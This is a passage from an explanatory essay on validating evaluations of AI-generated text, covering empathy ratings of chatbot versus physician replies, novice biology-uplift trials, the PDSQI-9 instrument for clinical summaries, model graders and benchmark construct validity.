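Empathy ratings are harder to check because there is no answer key. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the subject. The researchers took 195 questions that doctors had answered on a public Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT. Three health professionals from a team of five judged each pair of replies without being told who wrote them. The evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6 per cent of 585 evaluations.

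Ayers and colleagues measured empathy with one item, "the empathy or bedside manner provided", which had five options from "not empathetic" to "very empathetic". The chatbot averaged 3.65 and the doctors 2.15, but the chatbot's replies were also longer, averaging 211 words to the doctors' 52. The researchers acknowledge that raters may have mistaken length for empathy, that nobody had piloted or validated the item, and that the raters were co-authors of the study.

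The researchers tried to address length by looking at the doctors' longer replies. The preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4 per cent when the doctor's reply was longer than the median, and to 62.0 per cent when it was in the longest quarter. This suggests that length mattered, but it does not show what would happen at equal length, because the longest quarter of the doctors' replies began at about 62 words, less than a third of the chatbot's average.

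Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, came closer to a fair comparison by instructing three chatbots to keep to the doctors' average of 125 words. GPT-4 averaged 140 words and scored 3.28 for empathy, against 2.43 for the doctors. Claude scored highest, at 3.62, but its replies averaged 198 words. The 0.85-point gap between GPT-4 and the doctors is smaller than the 1.5-point gap in the earlier study, though the questions, raters and models also differed. The doctors' replies varied far more in length than GPT-4's, so despite the similar averages, many pairs probably still had a short doctor's reply beside a much longer one from the chatbot.

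Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 such studies available by late 2024, of which 13 favoured a chatbot. They could pool 13 of the 15, and the chatbots' average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations. Fourteen of the 15 used unvalidated measures of empathy, most often a single item. The other used the ten-item CARE scale and found an advantage of 0.15, the smallest of any pooled study that favoured the chatbot. The Reddit study found 1.91. The CARE result comes from one study of four patient emails, so it cannot show that better measurement would shrink the effect everywhere. CARE was also designed for in-person consultations, so its validation may not extend to written replies.

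None of the 15 studies collected ratings from the people who had asked the questions. In some, patients gave ratings in their place, but these have not settled the matter. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, describes one study in which 64 patients rated ChatGPT 4.18 for empathy and doctors 2.70.

In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel gave doctors and a chatbot the same median score of 4 for messages about patient education, although the doctors' scores reached higher.

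A rater's beliefs about the author also affect ratings. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) showed replies to 65 of the Reddit questions to 1,454 members of the public, who imagined being the patient. Each person read one reply and was told, truthfully or not, that a doctor or a chatbot had written it. These are the average empathy scores.

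| Actual author | Told "doctor" | Told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot's text scored about one point higher than the doctors' text, and the label "doctor" raised the score of either by about 0.3 points. If empathy is a property of the text, those 0.3 points are construct-irrelevant. If empathy is the patient's feeling that somebody understands, the label may help produce it.

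The study also offers some convergent evidence. Research assistants who did not know who wrote each reply coded the replies for relationship-building features, such as reassurance and validation of the patient's feelings. These features predicted the public's empathy scores for both kinds of reply. The discriminant evidence is weaker. Ratings of quality, trust, liking and overall goodness followed the same pattern as empathy, so the public may have been recording a general preference for the chatbot's replies. The clinicians in the Reddit study distinguished quality from empathy better, with correlations between the two ratings of 0.59 for doctors' replies and 0.32 for the chatbot's.

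A check for convergent evidence can also show that two measures disagree without showing which one is wrong. In *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots in response to temporomandibular dysfunction*, a study of questions about jaw disorders, experts rated one reply as highly empathetic, while an automated empathy detector classed it as not empathetic at all. Patients' ratings would be a better way to resolve the disagreement than ratings from another panel of experts.

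### From scored plans to practical performance

AI safety evaluators want to know whether a model would help an untrained person carry out dangerous biological work. A relatively cheap method is to have novices write plans with and without the model and ask experts to score them. The scores are useful for this purpose only if people with better plans would also do better in practice. Yet most public studies with human participants have tested how well people write plans or find information, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

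Their own trial measured practical performance by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models, and following them for eight weeks in a laboratory. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. The forecasters were not scoring individual plans, but an expert who scores a plan as workable makes a similar prediction, so this error is a reason for caution about plan scores.

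Written tests have given a different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent, making them about three and a half times as accurate. The paper says 4.16 times, but that figure is an odds ratio. On the one long-form test, the AI group scored 0.534 and the control group 0.582, a difference that was not significant.

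The results do not rule out that AI gave practical help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further through most of the tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its completion rates cannot be used to estimate the risk from current models.

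The two studies also don't directly test whether plan scores predict performance, because they involved different people and tasks. A direct test would have the same novices write plans for experts to score, then attempt a harmless practical task. If people with high-scoring plans got no further than the rest, the scores would have failed to predict performance. Researchers would need to record how far each person got, not just whether they succeeded, because nine successes among 153 people are too few to correlate usefully with plan scores.

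Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, ran this kind of test on proposals for language model research, some written by people and some by an AI system. Experts had already scored the proposals. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of them to other researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. New reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

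| Average score out of 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas led the human ideas on every measure at first but ended up behind, though their final deficit was not statistically significant when each project counted once. For most qualities, the early and late scores of the same idea were only weakly correlated. Unreliable ratings could explain part of this, because if both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect relation between the underlying qualities would produce a correlation of only 0.5. But random error does not explain why the AI ideas lost nearly two points for effectiveness and the human ideas almost none. Early reviewers often had to assume that a method would work, while later reviewers could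 see the results.

Experts also scored the finished projects, so this outcome is not purely external. It is still a serious reason for caution about expert-scored plans, because plans from an AI system and from people can look equally good but differ in how well they work when carried out.

### What blinding, matching and planted errors cost

Blinding raters to the source keeps their opinions of AI out of the scores. Ayers and colleagues removed phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" and put the replies in random order. But a rater who sees a tidy 200-word reply beside a hurried 50-word one can probably guess who wrote each, so the hospital should ask raters to guess and should report how often they are right. Blinding also removes the effect of knowing the source, and patients may know that they are reading a chatbot's reply. Howcroft and colleagues cite a study of emotional-support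 chats in which AI-assisted replies lost their advantage in empathy once users learned that AI had helped write them. If the hospital plans to tell patients when a reply comes from a chatbot, it needs a second comparison in which raters are told the source of each reply.

Matching length removes one rival explanation but produces replies that neither side would normally write. The hospital would not install a chatbot limited to 50 words, and doctors do not normally have time to write 200. Length may also be part of the construct, if patients feel cared for when somebody takes the trouble to explain. It makes sense to score replies at their natural length when deciding whether to buy the chatbot, and at matched length to learn what the empathy item measures.

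Planted errors give the hospital a known right answer, which it lacks for empathy. An editor puts a wrong dose into a correct reply and changes nothing else, and each rater sees only one of the two versions. The hospital has to count false alarms as well as misses. If raters report an error in 80 per cent of the altered replies and also in 70 per cent of the originals, they are mostly suspicious of replies in general. Adding a confident and a cautious version of each reply would show whether tone hides errors from experts as it did from crowdworkers.

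Planted errors can be unrealistic in kind and in frequency. Editors tend to plant mistakes they can think of, so it is better to copy errors that a pharmacist has found in real replies. Raters who see a wrong dose in every fourth reply will also start looking for wrong doses. At that rate, a test with 30 planted errors needs only 120 replies, but at a more realistic rate of one in 50, it needs 1,500. The hospital could run the smaller test first to see whether raters can catch the errors, then add a few to routine scoring to see whether they still do.

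## A complete validation followed step by step: the PDSQI-9

Physicians use the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9) to judge AI summaries of patient records on nine attributes. In *Development and validation of the provider documentation summarization quality instrument*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe an expert panel, a pilot, a main study with a planned sample size and several statistical checks. Few instruments for AI text have as much evidence behind them. The journal version appeared in June 2025, five months after a preprint with the same main results.

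### From doctors' notes to AI summaries

The PDSQI-9 is based on the PDQI-9. *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (Stetson, Bakken and colleagues, 2012) tested the earlier form on notes written by clinicians. Raters compare a note with a description of an ideal one and score nine attributes from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Seven directors or assistant directors of training programmes and 24 attending physicians or chief residents scored admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.83.

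The same doctors also gave each note a single rating for general impression. Stetson and colleagues correlated this rating with the total score and used it to pick the best and worst notes for a known-groups comparison. A halo effect would have helped the form pass both tests, because a doctor's general impression of a note could also have shaped the nine scores.

The PDQI-9 does not separately rate some of the faults found in AI summaries. For example, it was not designed to capture hallucinations, which are statements that a model has made up (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*). The PDSQI-9 keeps seven of the PDQI-9's attributes and replaces the other two.

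| Attribute | Change | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date | Dropped | The model works from a fixed set of notes, so its summary cannot be more current than they are |
| Internally consistent | Dropped | Raters can mark many contradictions as errors of accuracy |
| Accurate | Kept, with attention to hallucinations | Models invent facts |
| Thorough | Kept, with attention to omissions | Models leave out important facts |
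| Useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized | Kept | They apply to summaries as well as notes |
| Cited | Added | A doctor needs to trace a statement to the note it came from |
| Stigmatizing | Added, with a yes/no answer | A summary can repeat or introduce language that demeans a patient |

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, had already left out "useful" because the researchers found its definition, "the note is extremely relevant", too ambiguous to apply. The PDSQI-9's raters had more information for judging usefulness. They knew the specialty of the doctor who would read each summary, and a surgeon and a family doctor need different things from the same record.

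### A panel that also ran the pilot

A nine-person panel that included clinicians, data scientists and technologists settled the attributes and their scales in three rounds of a semi-Delphi process. Three senior physicians then piloted the form. Going by the initials in the paper, all three had sat on the panel, and they later trained the raters for the main study.

These physicians were well placed to find awkward scales or missing instructions, but less likely to notice an unclear definition, because they had helped write the definitions and knew what they meant. Their training probably also included explanations that are not on the form. A hospital that downloads the PDSQI-9 gets only the written scoring rules, so its doctors may agree with each other less than the study's raters did.

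All nine panel members and all seven raters co-wrote the paper, so the evidence for content validity consists of the developers' own agreement. An earlier review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024), lists Epic Systems as the affiliation of three panel members, one of whom was a pilot physician. Epic sells software for patient records and is developing AI tools for it, so it has an interest in how people judge such summaries. None of this shows that the items are biased, but Croxford and colleagues could have tested content validity by giving the intended construct and the nine attributes to doctors and nurses at another hospital, and asking which attributes were irrelevant and what was missing.

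### Two hundred patients, seven physicians

The main study used real patient records from UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. The team started from 1.8 million visits between March and December 2023, according to a university news article, *CU Researcher Introducing a New Standard for Evaluating AI in Clinical Summarization* (Lammert, 2025). The team selected 200 patients across 11 specialties. For each patient, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B or Llama 3 8B summarised the notes from three to five earlier visits for a doctor who was about to see the patient. Of the 200 summaries, 92 were written for primary care doctors.

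Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations of 200 summaries, an average of about four per summary. The paper's abstract refers to 779 summaries, but that is the number of evaluations. Each evaluation took about 10 minutes, for a total of roughly 130 hours. The researchers planned the sample to give at least 80 per cent power for estimating reliability. They also published the form, its scoring rules and three worked examples with the notes, summary and scores. By contrast, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a 2026 study of 292 cases at a Dutch hospital, gave its raters written instructions but no training session. Croxford and colleagues also used whole records, which makes their study far more realistic than the CLEAR pilot.

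### What 0.867 means for one doctor

Croxford and colleagues report an overall ICC of 0.867 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575. The two figures look inconsistent, but the ICC describes the average of five raters. Converted to a single rater, it is

0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867) = 0.57

which is almost the same as alpha. A hospital that assigns one doctor to each summary should expect a reliability of about 0.57, or moderate by Koo and Li's labels. Two doctors would reach 0.72 and three would reach 0.80, if they resemble the study's raters.

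The published confidence interval for the ICC runs from 0.867 to 0.868, which is implausibly narrow. The usual calculation for five raters and 200 summaries gives an interval of about 0.83 to 0.89. The estimate may well be right, but the hospital should not treat it as exact to the third decimal place.

Agreement was much worse on some attributes, such as "comprehensible", where alpha was only 0.146. This is most likely because nearly all the summaries were easy to understand, which left little real variation for the physicians to agree about. They may also have had different ideas of what makes a summary comprehensible. In either case, one physician's scores on this attribute are weak evidence of whether one summary is clearer than another, and readers can't see this from the overall coefficient.

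Lammert reports that the team treated a 4 from one doctor and a 5 from another as a minor difference, but a 1 and a 5 as a breakdown in consensus. This is sensible for a single summary. However, when most scores are 4 or 5, the difference between them is most of the information the form provides, so treating it as minor becomes a problem.

### Structure, length and deliberately bad summaries

Croxford and colleagues organise their evidence by type of validity, much as Messick did. For structural validity, they report a factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha. The factor analysis found four factors, which they interpret as organisation, clarity, accuracy and utility. Together, these factors explain 58 per cent of the variance. "Synthesized", the attribute for combining facts from different notes into one account, fitted none of them well. That matters because synthesis is much of what separates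 a summary from a list of extracts.

The PDSQI-9 paper calls this factor analysis confirmatory but chooses the number of factors from the data, so the structure remains a hypothesis to test on new ratings. The nine attributes are also spread over four factors, so some factors depend on very few attributes and are less likely to reappear in a new sample.

The overall Cronbach's alpha was 0.879, with an interval from 0.867 to 0.891. Nine attributes and 779 evaluations would produce an interval of about that width, so this alpha seems to measure how closely the attributes vary together. It implies an average correlation between them of about 0.45. As with QAMAI, a real overall quality could cause that correlation, but so could a halo effect or a mix of strict and generous raters.

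The alphas for single attributes must measure how consistently raters scored each attribute, because an attribute scored with one question has no other items to vary with. They are therefore a second measure of inter-rater reliability and provide no evidence about the structure of the form.

For substantive validity, the researchers correlated the scores with the length of the notes. Summaries of longer notes scored lower on "succinct" (−0.200) and "organized" (−0.190). This makes sense, since a long record is harder to condense, but note length accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variance in either score. The p-values, 0.029 and 0.037, correspond to roughly 120 observations if the tests were two-sided, so the analysis apparently did not include all 200 summaries. If the researchers tested all nine attributes, neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple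 tests.

A stronger correlation would still be indirect evidence of how the physicians arrived at their scores. Interviews or a record of which notes each physician opened would address this directly.

The last claim is "discriminant validity", by which Croxford and colleagues mean a known-groups comparison, in which high-quality summaries scored better than low-quality ones (p < 0.001). But the researchers produced the two groups with prompts aimed at the form's own attributes. If a prompt tells a model to write a disorganised summary and physicians then give it a low score for "organized", this shows that the model followed instructions and that the physicians could see the difference. A form that failed this test would be nearly useless. The comparison does not show whether the PDSQI-9 can distinguish two summaries when both models were prompted to write well but one summary lists a drug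 dose that the patient's doctor has since changed.

If the reliability analysis included the summaries that were deliberately varied in quality, that variation could also have raised the reliability figures, because raters agree more easily when outputs differ widely. The headline results do not compare the form's scores with an independent measure, such as a pharmacist's count of errors in the same summaries. This is the most important gap, since the form's main purpose is to show whether a summary is safe to rely on.

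### Handing the form to a model grader

In their grader study, Croxford and colleagues estimated that each ten-minute evaluation by a doctor costs about $50, and they tested whether language models could apply the form instead. They reused the 200 summaries, keeping 160 for development and 40 for testing. The best grader, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples in its prompt, took 22 seconds and cost five cents per evaluation.

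The grader's median score over seven runs had an ICC of 0.818 with the physicians' median. This figure is again for an average, here of the two medians, and is equivalent to 0.69 for a single median. The published interval, 0.772 to 0.854, is much narrower than 40 summaries would allow. It fits a little over 300 separate scores, which suggests that the researchers pooled the scores for different attributes. If so, some of the agreement arises because summaries tend to score higher on some attributes than on others, and that part doesn't show whether the grader can tell a good summary from a bad one.

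The grader tended to give higher scores than the physicians. The median difference was zero, but the middle half of the differences ran from 0 to +1. Replacing one of the seven physicians with the grader did not significantly change the ICC, but one rater in seven would have to be quite bad to change it significantly.

All this evidence concerns the grader. The study uses the physicians' scores as the standard, so if polished prose misled the physicians, a grader that reproduced their mistakes would look accurate. The ICC fell to 0.710 on a second task, summaries of patients' diagnoses from another hospital's records, but that task also used a different rubric. Croxford and colleagues left validation in other health systems to future work.

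### The form at a German hospital

Some of that work has since appeared. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, used clinicians' ratings from Essen University Hospital of German summaries written by Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025. The clinicians had used adapted versions of the PDSQI-9 to score 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports on seven criteria and 97 summaries of nursing documentation on ten.

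Agreement among the clinicians was 0.96 for the reports and 0.80 for the nursing summaries' five-point scales. This looks far better than the original alpha of 0.575, but Pakull and colleagues used Gwet's coefficient, which corrects for chance in a different way. For two categories, it sets chance agreement at

2q(1 − q)

where q is the share of ratings in one category. In the earlier example, two clinicians called 90 per cent of replies safe and agreed on 84 per cent of them, which gave a kappa of only 0.11. Gwet's chance agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the coefficient is (0.84 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.80. The clinicians have not become any better at agreeing on which replies are unsafe. The grader study shows the same gap on real scores, with an alpha of 0.677 and a Gwet coefficient of 0.826 for the same comparison.

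The German results therefore show that clinicians in another country could use the form and rarely gave very different scores, but not that they agreed about which summaries were better. The hospital had also adapted the form for medical reports, and its version had no criterion for citations, synthesis or stigmatising language, so the original four factors could not have reappeared in full.

Pakull and colleagues mainly studied model graders, and their findings are less encouraging than those from Wisconsin. They tested six open-weight models, and the configuration that agreed best with the clinicians on the five-point scales was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with example judgements in its prompt. Substituting it for the clinicians changed 57.2 per cent of the scores. Compared with the clinicians, it overrated the medical reports on "accurate" by 0.66 points and on "succinct" by 1.31 points, and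 underrated them on "thorough" by 0.48.

The average error rose for every model when the researchers gave the graders the detailed definitions from the clinicians' training materials. In Wisconsin, Croxford and colleagues had concluded that clear definitions were the key to an accurate grader. The studies used different languages, models and versions of the form, so their findings don't directly contradict each other, but a definition that works for doctors evidently needs a separate test before a model uses it.

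### Why many teams still use something else

Other researchers have continued to adapt the older form themselves. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a June 2026 study, removed "up-to-date" and "synthesized" from that form and added a question on whether the summary was free from hallucination. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, from July 2026, also added a hallucination item and summed the nine scores for a total out of 45. A discharge note with an invented diagnosis could score 1 for both accuracy and hallucinations, 5 for everything else, and still total 37.

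Official guidance may contribute to this, since the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body, recommends the PDQI-9 for AI discharge summaries in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*. Suki, a company that sells AI software for writing clinical notes, has criticized both forms. According to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*, Suki's researchers consider existing measures poor at capturing factual accuracy and are exploring their own rubric. They have an obvious commercial interest, but their complaint is hard to dismiss because no one has compared PDSQI-9 scores with independent error counts.

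Each altered form needs some new evidence. Adding a hallucination item to the PDQI-9 improves its coverage, but the 2012 reliability results may not apply to the new item, and the PDSQI-9's results may not apply to a form with different wording.

### From older models to current ones

The three models in the validation study date from 2023 and 2024, and one of them, Llama 3 8B, was small even then. Current models probably make fewer errors in summaries, and the errors they do make are likely to be harder to spot. Some of the evidence should still apply, because the panel's reasons for including omissions and invented facts do not depend on which model wrote the summary, and the published scales will be just as clear to a new rater.

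Reliability is more fragile because it depends on how much the summaries differ in true quality. If that variance shrinks while the physicians' inconsistency stays the same, reliability falls.

| Variance in quality between summaries | Reliability of one rater | Average of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| As in the validation study | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Half as large | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| A quarter as large | 0.25 | 0.62 |

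The form and the raters are the same in every row. "Comprehensible" may already be an example of the bottom row, and other attributes could become examples too as models improve.

The German ratings suggest that clinicians still find faults in the summaries. The grader could give at most 5, and its scores for "succinct" were on average 1.31 points higher than the clinicians', so the clinicians' average for the medical reports was at most 3.69. For "accurate" it was at most 4.34. But a low average doesn't mean that the scores vary enough to be useful. If almost every summary is a little too long, the clinicians can agree on a 3 or a 4 every time, and their scores won't identify the best summary.

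How carefully raters read also matters more when errors are subtle. The notes for a typical patient in the validation study ran to about 3,000 words and the summary to about 300. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a physician would need nearly 14 minutes to read them, before answering any of the form's 11 questions. The physicians averaged about 10 minutes in all, so they must have skimmed. Skimming is normal for doctors who know where to look in a record, and they would still catch an invented operation or a missing cancer diagnosis, but they would be much less likely to notice a dose copied from the second of five notes when the fourth had changed it.

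A hospital adopting the PDSQI-9 could therefore keep the form and repeat part of the study. Three of its own doctors could score about 50 summaries from the model it plans to use, and the hospital could calculate reliability for each attribute. A pharmacist with no time limit could check the same summaries against the full notes. If summaries with serious errors score almost as high on "accurate" as those without, the hospital needs to give its raters more time or a narrower task, such as checking every drug and dose, before it relies on the form to judge safety.

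## How validating an expert instrument differs from validating a benchmark

A hospital might consider a benchmark before paying doctors to score summaries with the PDSQI-9. Its staff could write 500 questions about a set of patient records, such as which drug a patient is allergic to, and fix the answers in advance. A system that answers 460 correctly scores 92 per cent. That score describes the system. No doctor has to read anything, and a program that checks the same answers against the key will always produce the same score.

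When a hospital doctor gives an AI system's summary 2 out of 5 for accuracy, the score describes that summary. The doctor is part of the instrument, so validation has to cover how she reads as well as how the form is worded. To conclude anything about the system, the hospital must also generalise from the summaries it sampled to those the system will write next month. Suppose its doctors read perfectly and find no dangerous error in 50 summaries. A system that makes such an error in 6 per cent of its summaries has only about a 5 per cent chance of that result (0.94^50), so the hospital can more or less rule out a rate that high. But a system with a rate of 2 per cent has a 36 per cent chance, so the hospital can't rule out that rate.

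To generalize from the benchmark's results, the hospital also has to assume that the 500 questions represent all the others it could have written, and that a system that correctly answers questions about a record will put the right facts into a summary.

| | Benchmark | Expert instrument |
|---|---|---|
| What a score describes | A system's answers to fixed tasks | One output, as a particular rater read it |
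| Content validity | The tasks cover the situations in the claim | The items cover the qualities that matter |
| Typical errors | Contamination (the model saw the questions in training), wrong answer keys, saturation (leading systems score near the maximum) | Severe or lenient raters, standards that drift over time, halo effects |
| Reliability | Consistency across runs, wordings and samples of tasks | Consistency across raters, occasions and items |
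| Evidence required | Checks of the key, tests for contamination, comparison with other benchmarks and with real work | Panel review, pilot interviews, rater agreement, planted errors, independent error counts |
| Shelf life | Ends when the questions leak or leading systems stop getting them wrong | The items can outlast a model, but reliability needs a new check when the outputs or raters change |

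Repeating a test doesn't reduce the effect of errors in its answer key. If 25 of the 500 answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system scores 95 per cent every time. A system that scores 98 per cent must have given some of the same wrong answers, which would suggest that it had seen the key. By contrast, the effect of differences in raters' severity shrinks when the hospital averages over more doctors, though averaging doesn't correct for a problem that all the doctors overlook.

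### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark developers support their claims. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts in machine learning and language processing reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. Of these papers, 78.2 per cent defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, which is about 37 per cent of all the benchmarks. A later passage in the paper, however, applies the 47.8 per cent to the whole set.

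The figures for reused data are also inconsistent. The paper's recommendations give 38.2 per cent as the share of benchmarks that reuse earlier benchmarks or human exams, but its results give 42.6 per cent for earlier benchmarks alone, so the true share is probably at least 42.6 per cent. Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53.4 per cent offered some evidence of construct validity.

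These reviewers were experts filling in a form, so their reliability matters too. Bean and colleagues had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, and chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, which makes the shares approximate. The shares also leave out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference, including some of the most widely cited ones.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Nearly all of them have an equivalent for a rating form, given here in the right-hand column.

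| Recommendation for benchmarks | Nearest equivalent for a rating form |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Define each quality before writing items |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check whether length, tone or formatting changes the scores |
| Build a representative set of tasks | Sample outputs from the cases the system will meet |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Revalidate a borrowed form such as DISCERN |
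| Prepare for contamination | Keep some outputs away from the people revising the form |
| Compare models with statistical methods | Report intervals that allow for differences between raters and cases |
| Analyse the errors | Read the outputs on which raters and outside checks disagree |
| Justify construct validity | Write out the argument from score to decision |

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems that its developers present as a probe of informal reasoning. A model can reason correctly and still get a sum wrong, so they suggest accepting a mathematical expression as the answer and letting the scoring program calculate the result. Models also do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the originals leaked into training data. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for school maths but want more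 clarity when people use it as evidence of logical reasoning.

### Benchmarks with the same label

Developers can check a benchmark against others with the same aim. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped benchmarks with similar aims under labels such as "reasoning" or "bias", and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Their method adapts Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod design.

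Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, with rankings often matching as closely across labels as within them. These benchmarks may fail to separate reasoning from knowledge, or models that are good at one may really be good at the other. Correlations alone cannot distinguish these explanations, just as they cannot distinguish a halo effect from a real overall quality in ratings.

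BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure social bias, but it ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. This matters in practice because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for recent commercial models.

Such a study is feasible because running another model through a benchmark needs no new raters. Repeating it for expert instruments would require several groups of experts to apply several forms to the same outputs. The correlations would also mean something different, because Desai and colleagues compared models, whereas QAMAI's developers, for example, correlated scores for individual answers. A form might rank five systems correctly by their average scores and still miss a potentially fatal error in one summary out of a hundred.

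### One argument from evidence to claim

Salaudeen and colleagues organise benchmark validity around the claim being made. They first ask whether the claim concerns a criterion, which is directly measurable, or a construct. They then consider five kinds of validity: content, criterion, construct, external (whether results hold in other settings) and consequential (whether using the results leads to good outcomes). Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a version for policymakers, reduces this to what is claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match.

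Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Suppose a developer claims only that a model can answer questions of this kind accurately. GPQA measures that directly, so the developer mainly has to show that the questions cover the three subjects and that the result holds for new questions and settings. The evidence for coverage is fairly good because subject experts wrote the questions, though they may have neglected some topics.

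If the developer claims that the model has a general ability to reason, all five kinds of validity need serious evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues find most of that evidence missing from the paper that introduced GPQA. The paper does not show that scores rise with other measures of reasoning or predict later performance. A model might also do well by remembering facts. An employer who took the score as proof of general reasoning and replaced scientists with the model could cause harm, even if every answer in the key was right.

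The framework treats benchmarks, user studies and expert assessments alike as measurement instruments, so anyone who bases a claim on a score from any of them has to justify the inference. A hospital that gives 50 summaries an average of 4.5 on the PDSQI-9 and announces that the system "understands patients" has made the same leap as a developer who infers reasoning from a GPQA score. Distinguishing benchmarks from expert instruments is still useful in practice because it helps an investigator decide where to look for errors first: in the answer key and training data for a benchmark, and in the raters for an expert instrument.

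### HealthBench, where experts write and a model scores

Some evaluations combine both designs. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 health conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. A model grader then decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The physicians never see replies from later systems, so they have to anticipate what might be wrong with those replies when they write the criteria for each conversation.

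The score depends on evidence about the criteria, the task sample and the grader. Experts have to provide evidence that the criteria are relevant, cover the dangers and carry sensible weights. The task sample has to resemble real conversations, and *ClinConsensus* notes that models generated most of HealthBench's conversations. The grader has to apply each criterion as a physician would. Strong evidence about one part does not make up for weak evidence about another, since even a perfect grader will miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

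OpenAI tested the grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts, and Borgohain and Mariathas report that it reached a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 averages how well a grader identifies the criteria a reply meets and how well it identifies the criteria the reply fails. Physicians judged 77 per cent of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them that often but have a macro F1 of only 0.44. Agreement between the grader and physicians ranged from 55 to 75 per cent, the same range as among physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on a medical model, reports a similar result for another grader. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on the same data, compared with 0.672 for physicians judged against their colleagues.

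These figures cover only the physicians' verdicts on 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations, whereas most of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria belong to a single conversation. Graders may treat the two types differently. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria and stricter on the consensus ones, so the medical model's developers chose not to compare their scores with published HealthBench results.

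Agreement on single criteria also doesn't guarantee that the total score is right. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a similar medical benchmark, the grader reached a macro F1 of 0.76, and physicians largely approved the criteria. Yet the grader's total scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with physicians' scores for the same cases. Inconsistent scoring by physicians could explain part of the gap. Another likely cause is that the physicians noticed things that no criterion covered.

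### Errors that no criterion anticipates

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this with planted errors. They took replies from OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one medical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, leaving the rest of the reply unchanged. They then scored both versions with each benchmark's own rubric and grader. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the altered replies, and in 80 per cent of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

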